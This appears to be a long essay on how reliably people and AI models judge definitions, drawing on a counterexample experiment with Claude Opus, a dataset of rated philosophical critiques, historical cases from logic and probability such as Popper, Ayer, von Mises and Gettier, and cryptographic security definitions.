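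On average, the human raters accepted 32% of the 60 counterexamples, while Opus accepted 60%. Opus disagreed with 108 of the 300 individual human verdicts, and in 96 of those cases it accepted a counterexample that the human had rejected. Opus was judging its own counterexamples, and Lu and colleagues found that checking helped least when a model checked its own work.

Some cases were easy to judge. One definition required neighbours to live close together, and Opus offered the counterexample of a rural family whose nearest neighbour is two miles away. The human raters and Opus, acting as judge, rejected this because two miles can be close in the country. Other cases divided the raters. One definition of "to accuse" was "to say someone did something wrong", and the counterexample was a mother telling her child, "You left the milk out again." Three of the five raters accepted it. One thought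 that the mother was accusing the child and that the definition covered this. The fifth said the definition was ambiguous because it might require the act to be wrong, or only require the speaker to present it as wrong.

The complaint was fair. It shows that people can disagree about a counterexample while agreeing about the case, because they may be evaluating two different definitions with the same wording.

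### How much the raters agreed

The ten possible pairs of human raters agreed on between 57% and 78% of the counterexamples. But two people who both reject most items will agree often even if they decide at random. Cohen's κ (kappa) allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The pair with the highest raw agreement, 78%, would have agreed about 66.7% of the time by chance, so their κ is (0.78 − 0.667) / (1 − 0.667), or about 0.34. Across the ten pairs, κ ranged from 0.10 to 0.38, which statisticians usually describe as slight to fair. Individual humans agreed with Opus about as well as they agreed with each other, with human-Opus κ ranging from 0.23 to 0.46.

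A simple model illustrates the risk of relying on one evaluator. Suppose that every counterexample is either valid or invalid, and that each rater misjudges one in five, independently of the others. Two raters would then agree on 68% of the items, which is the actual average for the ten pairs of raters. To match the raters' 32% acceptance rate, 20% of the counterexamples would have to be valid. Out of a hundred, a rater would accept 16 of the 20 valid ones and 16 of the 80 invalid ones, so half of the counterexamples they accepted would be invalid. If five such raters decided by majority vote, about 80% of the counterexamples they accepted would be valid.

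The actual raters probably weren't independent. If they shared a mistaken idea of what a neighbour is, they would agree more without being more accurate. Some of their disagreement may also have come from differences in strictness, or from ambiguity, as in the milk example, so one in five is not a measured error rate. But agreement this low is hard to reconcile with the idea that people can easily confirm a fault once someone has pointed it out, even though the poker player found it easy.

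### Longer definitions, not better ones

Drucker and Mahowald used Opus to judge the full chains. Because Opus was much more lenient than the humans, they suggest treating its acceptance rates as upper limits. When Opus had both roles in a chain, it accepted 69% of the first counterexamples, 42–50% of those in the next two rounds, and 17–30% in the last five. In the mixed chains, the rate fell from 48% at the start to 9% after 50 rounds.

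Over those 50 rounds, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95. Opus also scored the definitions from 1 to 5 for accuracy and conciseness. Accuracy rose modestly for two rounds and then stopped rising, while conciseness fell from 4.9 to 1.7. Many of the later definitions read like lists of special cases. Showing the models the earlier rounds made almost no difference.

In the first rounds, when accuracy was still rising, valid counterexamples may well have become rarer because the definitions were improving. That explanation doesn't fit the next 48 rounds well. It is more likely that the remaining faults were too unusual for the models to find, or that the repairs introduced new faults as they removed old ones.

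The design of the loop also contributed, because the reviser had to change the definition in response to every counterexample, valid or not. By the end of the mixed chains, about nine in ten of these changes were responses to counterexamples that even a lenient judge rejected. The experiment therefore shows the effect of revising a definition without first checking the counterexamples. A loop in which a panel of people removed the invalid ones might have done better, but Drucker and Mahowald did not try this.

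Definitions of some concepts were consistently easier to attack. Opus accepted 55% of the counterexamples to definitions of "neighbor" and 52% for "to forgive", but only 12% for "mistake" and 15% for "to cheat". A low rate may mean that a definition has few faults or that the model is bad at finding them. The definitions of "expert" never stabilized. The requirement that an expert must understand principles, rather than merely know things, was added and removed about four times per chain.

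The accuracy scores are the least reliable, because they come from the same model that accepted so many counterexamples the humans rejected. The experiment can't show whether evaluating definitions is easier than producing them, since the people in it only evaluated. Drucker and Mahowald point out that philosophers improve their analyses over long periods, and that a fair comparison would have people play the game too. Stronger models than Opus 4.5 now exist, and they may play the game better.

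### Rating critiques of philosophical positions

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) reached a more encouraging result with philosophical arguments in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. They start from the view that people can judge an argument more easily than the conclusion it supports. For example, philosophers disagree about whether utilitarianism is true, but many agree on which objections to it are serious.

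The dataset contains 951 critiques of 442 short texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory, politics and AI safety. Models wrote about half of the critiques. Raters scored each critique from 0 to 1 in several respects, including how central the disputed claim was to the text and how far the critique refuted that claim, and then gave an overall score. They did not see who had written a critique, though they could often guess. Rating a short critique took 5 to 15 minutes. Emery Cooper rated nearly all of them, and five others rated some.

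One of the texts is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. According to one critique, the argument fails because the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this critique 0, 0 and 0.05, since the premise only describes what somebody believes. Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. Another critique locates the "ought" in the second premise, because saying that all her beliefs are true means, among other things, that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. The same three raters gave this critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

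To measure agreement, Cooper and colleagues had four people rate the same 52 critiques without seeing one another's scores, and two more rate some of them. The raters then discussed their differences in seven to eight hours of meetings and also in writing. They were to change a score only for reasons related to the critique itself, not just because others disagreed.

Before the discussion, each rater's scores differed from the group's final average by between 0.081 and 0.127 on average. Afterwards, they differed by between 0.058 and 0.069. GPT-5, the best of the models tested, differed by 0.169. This comparison somewhat favours the humans, because their own final scores are part of the average. But GPT-5 also did worse in a comparison without that problem. On 209 critiques, Oesterheld's scores differed from Cooper's first scores by 0.139, while GPT-5's differed from them by 0.208.

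Long reasoning slightly improved Claude Opus 4.1's ranking of critiques and slightly worsened Claude Sonnet 4's. With proofs, by contrast, Pandit and colleagues found that more reasoning helped one open model tell good steps from bad, raising its score from 61 to 75. Cooper and colleagues guess that companies train models to reason mainly on mathematics and programming, and that the skill doesn't carry over. If that is right, a model's record at checking proofs is a poor guide to how well it will judge definitions.

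### What the raters disagreed about

Most of the large disagreements were about interpretation. Raters had read the text or the critique differently, or disagreed about how much detail a critique needs to count as a refutation. Some critiques were vague but pointed towards a good objection, and raters had to decide how much credit to give for an argument the writer might not have understood. In other cases, they disagreed about whether the text had already allowed for the objection.

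Discussion usually brought the raters' scores to within 0.3 of each other, and only three large disagreements remained. One concerned a claim that poverty does not make people less free, because only active interference by others can do that. The critic compared a person born without legs with a person whose government had removed their legs at birth, and found it odd to call only the second unfree to walk. The raters' overall scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.78 because they differed over how compelling the comparison was, and more explanation would probably not have changed that.

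Such disagreements were much rarer than misunderstandings. In one case, raters who held opposite views about a critique's conclusion still largely agreed on how strong the critique was.

### Why the two studies look so different

Part of the contrast comes from the scales. If two people score a critique 0.45 and 0.55, Cooper and colleagues record a small difference, but the same two people may disagree completely if they have to accept or reject a counterexample. κ also corrects for chance agreement, which the distances between scores do not. Cooper and colleagues mention that by one common measure of error, only a few of the best models did better than giving every critique the average score. Scores can therefore be fairly close even when the rater hasn't distinguished good critiques from bad.

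The raters were also answering different questions. To accept a counterexample to a definition of "game", you have to decide whether make-believe is a game, but you can rate how much trouble a critique causes for utilitarianism without deciding whether to reject the theory. A definition does little besides classify cases, so people evaluating one can't avoid judging the cases as easily.

The critiques were probably easier to judge as well. Many of the ones models wrote were plainly weak, and the long ones the researchers wrote were nearly always strong. Cooper and colleagues did add some critiques on which their best automated judges disagreed. But in Drucker and Mahowald's experiment, every counterexample came from a capable model trying to find a fault, and two-thirds came from rounds in which the most obvious faults may already have been gone.

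Context probably matters most. Cooper's raters had a text that argued for its position, long instructions about what each score meant, and later a chance to ask one another what they meant. Drucker and Mahowald's raters had one sentence and weren't told what the definition was for. Someone drafting a disciplinary code has to consider the mother and the milk, which someone teaching children the word "accuse" can ignore. Seven hours of discussion would probably have settled several of these raters' disagreements, though perhaps not the one about make-believe.

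A committee could give itself the same advantages by requiring proposers to state a definition's purpose and whether it reports usage or sharpens it. It could also have members judge each alleged counterexample independently before discussing it. This evidence suggests that these steps would remove many misunderstandings but do less to correct errors that all the members share. The raters in Cooper's group were colleagues who converged on one another's views, and no answer key exists to show whether those views were right.

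### The comparison nobody has made

Neither study compares evaluating with producing. A comparison would require the same people to write definitions of some terms and judge other people's definitions of similar terms, with both tasks scored the same way. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment or repeated the Counterexample Game with human players.

Scoring is the hard part, but experimenters could manage it for terms whose correct application is already settled, such as names of shapes or terms from the rules of an unfamiliar card game. They could ask some people to define "a winning hand" from a set of examples and others to judge definitions with a deliberate fault. They could vary how many hands the fault affects and whether it makes the definition too broad or too narrow. They could also tell some judges which hand to check, to separate finding a fault from confirming one.

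Such an experiment would measure how much easier evaluation is than production when the experimenters know the right answer. People judging a definition of deception have no known right answer to check it against, and they may not learn of a mistake until long after they have accepted the definition.

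## Definitions in logic and philosophy that held or failed

In several cases from logic and philosophy, later work has shown which faults, if any, experts missed when they judged a definition. A latent defect is a fault that was there from the start but that competent evaluators missed when they accepted the definition. Karl Popper's definition of closeness to the truth had a latent defect that can be demonstrated in two short paragraphs. The definition of a computable function has survived for ninety years, although Kurt Gödel, perhaps the best logician of the time, at first refused to accept it.

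### A correct definition that Gödel rejected

In the 1930s logicians wanted to define an effective method. Roughly, this is a finite list of exact instructions that a person could carry out with pencil and paper, in a finite number of steps and without ingenuity. Long multiplication is an example. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) recounts, the mathematician David Hilbert had asked for an effective method for deciding whether any given formula of a basic system of logic is provable. Anyone who found such a method could present it. But to prove that no such method exists, a logician needs a definition that covers every method, including those nobody has thought of.

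Alonzo Church proposed that the effectively calculable functions are the λ-definable ones, whose values people can work out by repeated substitution in a special notation. In this notation, the number 3 is an instruction to apply a function three times, and adding 2 means applying it twice more. Church's main evidence was that every calculable function he and his students tried turned out to be λ-definable.

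Gödel regarded Church's proposed definition of effective calculability as "thoroughly unsatisfactory", according to a letter Church wrote in 1935. Gödel suggested starting instead from axioms that express the generally accepted properties of effective calculability. He had his own candidate, general recursiveness, but didn't regard it as established either. Church and his student Stephen Kleene then proved that the two definitions define the same functions.

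As far as anyone knows, both definitions were already correct. Gödel was still right to remain unconvinced, because the definition's success on the functions people had tried gave him little reason to trust it on the others. The logician Emil Post complained that calling the proposal a definition "blinds us to the need of its continual verification".

### Turing's analysis of a person calculating

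Alan Turing's paper of 1936 gave Gödel the reason he lacked. Turing considered what a person does when calculating by rote, and argued roughly as follows:

1. The person writes on paper divided into squares, using a finite stock of symbols. With infinitely many symbols, some would be too alike to tell apart.
2. They can take in only a limited number of squares at a glance. For example, nobody can tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number.
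3. They have a finite number of relevant states of mind.
4. Their state of mind and the symbols they can see determine what they do next. Each step is simple, such as changing one symbol or moving a short distance along the paper.
5. A finite table can therefore list everything they will do, and a machine that follows the table can do the same calculation.

To add 1 to 4,999, for instance, a clerk starts at the right-hand digit. If it is a 9, the clerk writes 0, moves one square left and applies the same rules there. If it is any other digit, the clerk replaces it with the next digit up and stops. If the square is blank, the clerk writes 1 and stops. This turns 4,999 into 5,000 and takes one state of mind and eleven entries in the table, one for each digit and one for a blank square.

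Turing defined the computable functions as those that one of his machines can calculate. The definition can't be too broad, because a machine's table is a list of instructions that a person could follow. Turing argued that it isn't too narrow by analyzing how a human clerk computes.

Turing soon proved that his machines calculate exactly the λ-definable functions, so his definition covered the same functions as Church's. Gödel nevertheless called Turing's analysis "correct … beyond any doubt", and Church agreed that it had more immediate intuitive appeal than his own.

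Turing's analysis worked like a certificate, the extra material that makes an answer quick to check. People could test Church's definition on one function after another without ever finishing, but to evaluate Turing's they only had to judge a few claims about a person calculating with a pencil. If those claims are true, the definition covers every function such a person could calculate. The analysis isn't a certificate in the computer scientist's sense, because no program can check a claim about states of mind, but people found the claims much easier to judge than the definition as a whole.

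It also gave critics specific assumptions to dispute. In 1972 Gödel objected that the mind keeps developing, so the number of its states might grow without limit. That may be a good objection to treating all human thought as computation, but it hardly applies to a clerk following fixed instructions.

Turing could make this argument because the concept concerns a narrow activity whose steps people understand well. Deception is broader and less well understood.

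### Popper on closeness to the truth

Popper thought that all scientific theories are probably false, but that science still makes progress because later theories are closer to the truth. Kepler's ellipses, for example, describe the orbits of the planets better than Copernicus's circles. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), Popper tried to define "closer to the truth" using the statements that follow logically from a theory.

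Let True(A) be the set of true statements that follow from theory A, and False(A) the set of false ones. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) explains, Popper counted A as closer to the truth than B when:

True(B) ⊆ True(A) and False(A) ⊆ False(B), and at least one of the two pairs of sets is not equal.

In words, A has all of B's true consequences and no false ones that B lacks, and it improves on B in at least one of these respects. The definition works for true theories, where it ranks a theory that implies more above one that implies less, but it can never rank one false theory above another.

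The proof in *Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails* (Oddie and Cevolani, 2022) takes two short paragraphs and covers the two ways A might improve on B. Let f be any false consequence of A.

1. Suppose A has a true consequence, a, that B lacks. Then "a and f" is a false consequence of A. It can't follow from B, because a would then follow from B too. So A has a false consequence that B lacks.
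2. Suppose B has a false consequence, g, that A lacks. Then "if f then g" follows from B, and logicians count it as true because f is false. It can't follow from A, because A implies f and would then imply g too. So B has a true consequence that A lacks.

Either way, A fails one of the conditions for being closer to the truth than B.

The theory that the solar system has nine planets is false. Adding the true statement that the Sun is a star should make the theory at least slightly better. But the new theory also implies "there are nine planets and the Sun is a star", which is false and did not follow from the old theory. Removing a falsehood doesn't help either. If the theory is "there are nine planets, all made of green cheese", dropping the claim about cheese means the theory no longer implies "if there are nine planets, they are all made of green cheese", which counts as true because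 there are eight planets.

The encyclopedia illustrates the definition with a misleading diagram, in which truth and falsehood are overlapping regions. Enlarging one part of a theory without changing the other looks easy in the diagram, but true and false consequences combine to form further consequences. Oddie and Cevolani compare the picture to one of Escher's impossible drawings.

Raclavský (2014), in *Derivation Systems and Verisimilitude*, recounts that Pavel Tichý, a Czech logician, objected to the definition when Popper lectured in New Zealand in 1973. Tichý's six-page *On Popper's Definitions of Verisimilitude* (1974) and Miller's twelve-page *Popper's Qualitative Theory of Verisimilitude* (1974) appeared in the same journal issue that June. David Miller, a colleague of Popper's, had found the result independently. Smith (1984), in *What is Wrong with Verisimilitude*, also credits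 John Harris.

Popper (1996), in an introduction to *Realism and the Aim of Science* dated 1982, wrote that he had accepted the criticism "within minutes of its presentation" and wondered why he hadn't seen the mistake before. The mistake had been in print for about a decade. It was much easier to confirm than to find, though the delay may be partly because the definition was not being used. *Popper on verisimilitude* (2013), a blog post, says its author doesn't know of anyone who ever did the calculations for a live scientific theory. Anyone who had tried to show that Kepler's theory was closer to the truth than Copernicus's might have found the problem quickly.

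Comparing theories only by their true consequences, as Popper was tempted to do, would let anyone improve a false theory by adding nonsense. For example, adding the claim that all the planets are made of green cheese to the nine-planet theory would bring it closer to the truth, because the theory would gain the true statement "if there are nine planets, they are all made of green cheese". Many philosophers blame Popper's decision to count every logical consequence, however contrived. *Some Remarks on Popper's Qualitative Criterion of Verisimilitude* (Fine, 2019) defends the account as a structural criterion, on which one theory ranks above another if it is better in some respect and worse in none. We would still have to decide which respects matter, and that was the hard part of the original problem.

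Popper concluded that he didn't need the definition. People can sensibly say that Kepler was closer to the truth than Copernicus without defining "closer to the truth", much as Socrates' companions could recognise unjust acts without defining justice.

### Ayer's criterion of meaningfulness

A. J. Ayer's criterion of meaningfulness let almost everything in. Ayer wanted to show that metaphysical statements such as "the Absolute is lazy" are meaningless because no observation bears on them. The first edition of *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936) counted a statement as verifiable if, together with other premises, it implied an observation that those premises did not imply alone. Any statement can pass this test with a suitable premise. For example, "the Absolute is lazy" and "if the Absolute is lazy, this is white" together imply "this is white", which the second premise does not imply alone.

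Ayer acknowledged the problem in the 1946 second edition and restricted the extra premises. Under the new definition, a statement is directly verifiable if it reports an observation, or if it and some observation reports together imply a further report that those reports do not imply alone. It is indirectly verifiable if, with other premises, it implies something directly verifiable that those premises do not imply alone. Each of these premises must be true by definition, directly verifiable, or already shown to be indirectly verifiable. This restriction rules out the premise about the Absolute and whiteness.

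Church, whose definition Gödel had rejected, refuted the new criterion in a short review in 1949. His argument needs three unrelated observation reports, such as "it is raining", "the bell is ringing" and "the soup is hot". He uses them in a statement, D: "Either it is not raining and the bell is ringing, or the soup is hot and the Absolute is not lazy."

1. If it is raining, the first half of D is false, so the soup must be hot. "It is raining" doesn't imply this alone, so D is directly verifiable.
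2. If the Absolute is lazy, the second half of D is false, so the bell must be ringing. D doesn't imply this alone, so "the Absolute is lazy" is indirectly verifiable.

Any other statement can replace the one about the Absolute, unless D alone implies that the bell is ringing. In that case, the statement's falsity and the soup's being hot would together imply that the bell is ringing, so the statement's negation is directly verifiable. The criterion therefore admits either the statement or its negation in every case, and few people would call a statement meaningless if its negation is meaningful.

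The first version of Ayer's definition had the same kind of fault, so he knew what to look for when he revised it, but he still missed it. His revision blocked one particular trick but didn't remove its cause. Logic allows people to attach any statement to an observation with "if" or "or".

### Von Mises and random sequences

A definition can classify many cases correctly and still leave out something the concept requires. In 1919 the mathematician Richard von Mises wanted to base probability theory on individual random sequences, as geometry is based on points and lines. Bienvenu, Shafer and Shen (2009), in *On the history of martingales in the study of randomness*, trace how others examined and replaced his definition. For endless tosses of a fair coin, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails, it has two conditions:

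1. The proportion of 1s approaches ½ as the sequence continues.
2. The proportion still approaches ½ in any infinite subsequence chosen by place selection, meaning a rule that decides whether to include each term by looking only at its position and the terms before it.

The sequence 101010… meets the first condition but isn't random. A rule that takes every second term, starting with the second, picks out only 0s, so the sequence fails the second condition. Von Mises thought of such a rule as a gambler's way of deciding when to bet, and of the second condition as a ban on systems for beating the odds.

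The definition didn't specify which rules were allowed. If a rule can be any function, then for every sequence some rule picks out only its 1s, and no sequence is random. Popper and two others independently proposed allowing only rules that depend on a fixed number of preceding terms. Von Mises rejected this restriction because a simple algorithm can generate sequences that pass, and he did not think a predictable sequence could be random.

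Abraham Wald, a mathematician in Vienna, found a solution that von Mises accepted. Wald allowed any list of rules that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and announced in January 1936 that some sequences pass every rule on such a list. In 1940 Church suggested using all the computable rules, a class that logicians could by then define.

### Sequences that stay on one side

In July 1936 Jean Ville, a French student who had heard Wald present the idea in Vienna, announced that no list of rules would be enough. With a fair coin, the proportion of heads keeps crossing ½ as it approaches that value. Ville showed that for every list, some sequence passes all the rules even though its proportion of heads approaches ½ from only one side.

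Wald's method of building sequences shows how this can happen when the list is finite. Before writing each term, Wald notes which combination of rules would select it. He writes 1 the first time a combination comes up, 0 the second time, and keeps alternating.

Suppose the two rules are "take every term" and "take each term that follows a 1". Only the first rule applies to the first term, so it is 1. Both rules apply to the second term, which is also 1 because this combination is new. Both apply again to the third term, so it is 0. Only the first rule applies to the fourth, which is 0 as well. Continuing gives 110011001100…, in which half of all terms are 1s and half of those that follow a 1 are 1s.

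This sequence is far from random, and a third rule could easily show that. But the same method would then produce a new sequence that passes all three. For ten rules there are at most 1,024 combinations, and the terms for each combination run 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, so the 1s never fall behind the 0s or lead by more than 1,024. After a million terms, the proportion of 1s is within about 0.05 percentage points of a half, and it has never been below a half.

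For a fair coin, by contrast, the chance that heads never fall behind tails is about 8% over 100 tosses, 0.8% over 10,000 and 0.08% over a million, and it is zero over an endless sequence.

Infinite lists are harder, because each time a rule applies, a new rule might apply with it. The combination of rules would then never repeat, and every term the original rule selects would be the same. Lieb, Osherson and Weinstein (2018), in *Elementary Proof of a Theorem of Jean Ville*, avoid this by ignoring later rules on the list until the earlier ones have come up often enough. Their argument for finite lists takes about a page, and the general proof takes a few more. They call Ville's own proof "arduous".

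Ville's objection also applies to von Mises's own reason for the second condition. Suppose the list includes, for every whole number k, the rule "take the next term whenever the 1s lead by exactly k", and the 1s never fall behind. Whenever the counts are level, the next term must be a 1. If they were level infinitely often, the rule for k = 0 would pick out only 1s, and the sequence would fail the condition. So the 1s eventually lead by at least one for ever. The same argument then shows that they eventually lead by at least two for ever, then three, and so on. A gambler who starts with one coin and always bets one coin on 1 will never go broke, and their winnings will grow without limit. Von Mises's condition doesn't rule out such a sequence because the average profit per bet shrinks towards zero.

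### Evaluators who agreed on the facts

Ville's teacher Maurice Fréchet presented the objection at a conference in Geneva in 1937, before many of the world's leading probabilists. Von Mises, who wasn't there, accepted in his written reply that the sequences exist but saw no reason to change the definition. Wald complained that critics who used to say the definition excluded too many sequences were now saying it excluded too few. He also doubted that every long-run property of coin tosses matters as much as the proportion of heads.

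Von Mises and Wald regarded probability as an applied science, and only a finite number of rules matter in any application. The definition may have been good enough for that purpose. It is much less convincing as an account of an infinite random sequence, because von Mises had said that no betting system can win against such a sequence.

As Bienvenu and colleagues point out, Wald's proof that random sequences exist already contained a one-sided sequence, though Fréchet didn't mention this at the conference. Wald had thus published a counterexample to the definition he was defending. A reader could recognise it only by asking whether the sequence resembled coin tosses in ways the definition didn't mention.

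Ville's replacement definition was harder for experts to evaluate than the objection. Ville replaced rules for selecting terms with betting strategies that may vary the stake but never bet more than the gambler has. A sequence is random with respect to a strategy if the strategy's winnings stay below some limit. For every property that has probability zero, some strategy wins without limit on every sequence with that property. Von Mises admitted that he didn't understand the theory. Another leading probabilist, Bruno de Finetti, misstated Ville's definition in a summary of the conference, and Paul Lévy wrote in 1964 that he had never quite understood it. Fréchet's explanation was cryptic, and Ville's university didn't let him publish his proofs until it accepted his thesis in 1939.

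### From Ville to Martin-Löf

Most mathematicians had lost interest in defining random sequences by the 1950s. Andrei Kolmogorov revived the subject in the 1960s by measuring the complexity of a finite string as the length of the shortest program that produces it. A short program can produce a string of a million 1s, but most strings cannot be produced by a program much shorter than the string itself.

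Per Martin-Löf, a Swedish student working with Kolmogorov in Moscow, first thought of calling an infinite sequence random if all its opening stretches have nearly the greatest possible complexity. He then discovered that no sequence meets this condition, because the complexity always dips now and then. If he had published this definition, it would have failed as completely as Popper's.

Martin-Löf (1966), in *The Definition of Random Sequences*, instead defined a random sequence as one with no special property that a computer could use to expose it as non-random. A property counts as special if a program, given any positive number ε, however small, can list opening strings with a total probability of at most ε such that every sequence with the property begins with one of them.

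Ville's sequences fail this test. If ε is 1%, the program can list every string of 10,000 digits in which the 1s never fall behind the 0s. Fair coin tosses would produce one of these strings only about 0.8% of the time, and every infinite sequence whose 1s never fall behind begins with one of them. For a smaller ε, the program lists longer strings.

This definition covers every law that a program can test in this way, including laws nobody has stated yet, so it doesn't need a complete list of the laws that random sequences obey. It also keeps what von Mises wanted. As *Randomness* explains, each computable selection rule amounts to such a test, so every sequence that is random in Martin-Löf's sense also passes Church's version of von Mises's definition, but not the other way round.

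By the 1970s mathematicians had shown that definitions based on betting strategies and on a modified measure of complexity classify the same sequences as random. Martin-Löf's definition is now the most widely accepted, though Claus-Peter Schnorr, who worked on the betting version, argued that it excludes slightly too much. Nobody could have proposed Martin-Löf's definition in 1919, because it relies on the concept of computability, which logicians had not yet defined.

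### Gettier's cases

In 1963 Edmund Gettier published a three-page paper against the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. In the first of its two cases, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the person who will get the job has ten coins in their pocket. But Smith himself will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket, though he knows neither fact. His belief is justified and true, but it is true only by luck, so he doesn't know it.

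Most philosophers quickly accepted the verdict, although nobody could say exactly what knowledge is. A few have resisted. In 2003 Brian Weatherson argued that a theory as simple as this one might be worth keeping even if it conflicts with our intuitions about such cases.

Repairing the definition has been much harder. One early proposal also required that the belief not rest on a false one. This rules out Smith's case, because he falsely believed that Jones would get the job. But suppose a driver passes the only real barn in an area full of convincing fakes and thinks "that's a barn". The driver's belief doesn't rest on any obvious false belief, yet many philosophers deny that it is knowledge.

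Textbooks often say that philosophers had accepted the definition of knowledge as justified true belief since Plato, which would mean its flaw went unnoticed for more than two thousand years. Gettier was more cautious, citing similar definitions that Roderick Chisholm and Ayer had given in the 1950s and saying that Plato seemed to consider one and perhaps accept it. In 2015 Julien Dutant called the traditional story a legend, arguing that many earlier philosophers thought of knowledge as closer to infallible awareness. If Dutant is right, the definition in its modern form may have lasted only years or decades before Gettier's counterexamples.

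Similar cases had also been in print for some time. In 1948 Bertrand Russell described someone who looks at a stopped clock when it happens to show the right time. Russell used this to show that true belief isn't always knowledge, but it is equally a counterexample to defining knowledge as justified true belief if the person has good reason to trust the clock. Like readers of Wald's proof, Russell's readers had read a counterexample, but most didn't connect it with the definition it refutes.

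### How to look for each kind of defect

The defects in these definitions fall into three kinds, which evaluators have to look for in different ways.

| Definition | Proposed | Fault shown | Kind of defect | What showed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popper: closer to the truth | 1963 | 1974 | Collapse into triviality | A proof of two short paragraphs |
| Ayer: meaningful (revised) | 1946 | 1949 | Collapse into triviality | One specially built sentence |
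| Von Mises: random sequence | 1919, made precise in 1936 | 1936–39 | Missing requirement | About a page for finite lists of rules, more for infinite ones |
| Knowledge as justified true belief | By the 1950s | 1963 | Unimagined case | Two stories in three pages |

A definition collapses into triviality when it applies to everything or to nothing in the range where people need it to draw distinctions. An evaluator can look for this using logic, without knowing the right verdict on any difficult case. They only need to know that the term should apply to some things and not to others. They can start by trying to prove that the definition applies to one standard example and not to another. Nobody could have completed such a proof for Kepler and Copernicus using Popper's definition.

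To find a missing requirement, an evaluator needs to know what else the concept should guarantee, and that may not have been discovered yet. Von Mises proposed his definition in 1919, but Aleksandr Khinchin didn't prove the law describing how far the proportion of heads swings around ½ until 1924. An evaluator in 1919 could still have asked whether stable proportions were all that mattered about coin tosses, but would have had fewer laws to check the definition against.

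The first counterexample to a definition has to be invented, but it can make others easier to find. After Gettier, critics of later definitions of knowledge had a recipe for producing more. They could start with a justified belief that would normally be false because of bad luck, then add good luck that makes it true. Linda Zagzebski argued in 1994 that this recipe works against any definition that lets a false belief meet every condition except truth.

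The boundaries between these kinds aren't sharp. Ville's sequences are also cases that von Mises hadn't imagined, and many philosophers took Gettier's cases as evidence that the definition lacked a fourth condition. Still, the distinction can help a committee decide what to check first in a proposed definition of deception. The committee can test for triviality in an afternoon by asking whether any ordinary conversation would count as free of deception under the definition. For example, a definition that counts every misleading omission as deception may flag nearly everything an AI system writes, because any short answer leaves something out, and a reader could misunderstand as a result.

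## Security definitions that failed in new uses, and what the delays show

Cryptography is a better place than philosophy to test how well experts evaluate definitions. Cryptographers state exactly what an attacker may do and what counts as success, and many of them attack one another's work for a living. They can settle arguments by demonstration, such as a program that prints a scheme's secret key. *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (2026) contrasts cryptography with fields where measures of success are ambiguous or experiments are slow.

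Cryptographers usually prove that an encryption scheme meets a security definition by assuming that some mathematical problem is hard to solve. If someone finds a quick way to solve it, the scheme can fail even though the definition is sound. *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) treats this as the main worry about AI attackers, since the usual definitions already cover every efficient attacker, human or not. The definition is at fault when a scheme meets it, the problem stays hard, and attackers can still get at the secrets.

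### Secrecy as a game

Cryptographers call the standard definition of secrecy against an eavesdropper IND-CPA, short for "indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack". It describes a game:

1. The attacker receives the public key, which anyone can use to encrypt messages, and chooses two messages of equal length.
2. A referee picks one of them at random, encrypts it and gives the attacker the result, called the challenge.
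3. The attacker guesses which message it contains.

In the IND-CPA test, an attacker chooses two messages, sees an encryption of one, and guesses which it was. A scheme is IND-CPA secure if no efficient attacker can be right noticeably more than half the time, which is the success rate of random guessing. This rules out leaks that nobody has thought of yet. If encrypted messages revealed only whether a message contained the letter "q", the attacker could win by choosing one message with a "q" and one without. Shoup's *14 Years of Chosen Ciphertext Security* dates this idea of secrecy to 1984.

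The attacker in this game never sees anything decrypted, but real attackers sometimes do. RWTH Aachen's lecture notes *IND-CCA security* give the example of a mail server that expects an encrypted name followed by the text of a message. If it doesn't recognise the name, it replies "Invalid user" and repeats the name. With some encryption schemes, an attacker could swap the two parts of an intercepted message without decrypting it. The server would then treat the text as a name and send it back in the error message.

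A stronger definition, IND-CCA, covers such cases by letting the attacker request decryptions of ciphertexts, or encrypted messages ("CCA" stands for "chosen-ciphertext attack"). In the form that cryptographers usually mean, which Shoup dates to 1991, the attacker can keep making requests after receiving the challenge, but can't request the decryption of the challenge itself. LibreTexts' *Defining CCA Security* explains that without this rule no scheme could meet the definition, because the attacker could ask for the answer.

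### One rule written in four ways

Everyone agreed that the attacker may not have the challenge ciphertext decrypted, but Bellare, Hofheinz and Kiltz (2009) noticed in *Subtleties in the Definition of IND-CCA* that papers formalized this rule in different ways. Some applied it to the whole game, others only to the part after the attacker receives the challenge. Some made an attacker who broke the rule lose, while others excluded such attackers from the definition. These two choices give four versions of IND-CCA. Bellare and colleagues wrote in the 2015 journal version that the literature was inconsistent and that researchers assumed the differences didn't matter.

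An attacker who requests the decryption of a few random ciphertexts before the challenge exists has a tiny chance of including the one that later becomes the challenge. If the rule against requests about the challenge covers the whole game and the penalty is losing, the attacker loses in those rare cases and otherwise plays on. But if the definition covers only attackers who can never break the rule, this attacker is excluded completely, even if they would win almost every game. A scheme could then count as secure only because the attackers able to break it were excluded.

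Bellare and colleagues proved that the four versions are not all equivalent for public-key encryption. The four versions are equivalent for key encapsulation, where the ciphertext carries a random key rather than a message the attacker chose. So someone who worked mainly on key encapsulation could have assumed, correctly for their own purposes, that the wording made no difference.

Eighteen years passed between the 1991 definition and this discovery. An evaluator who read any one of the papers carefully could have found its definition exact, with nothing obviously wrong. To see the problem, the evaluator had to compare two papers and ask whether a theorem about one version also held for the other. In *On the Security Notions for Public-Key Encryption Schemes* (2004), Phan and Pointcheval had already hinted that timing mattered. They proved that requests made before the challenge can't replace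 requests made after it, or vice versa, however many the attacker gets.

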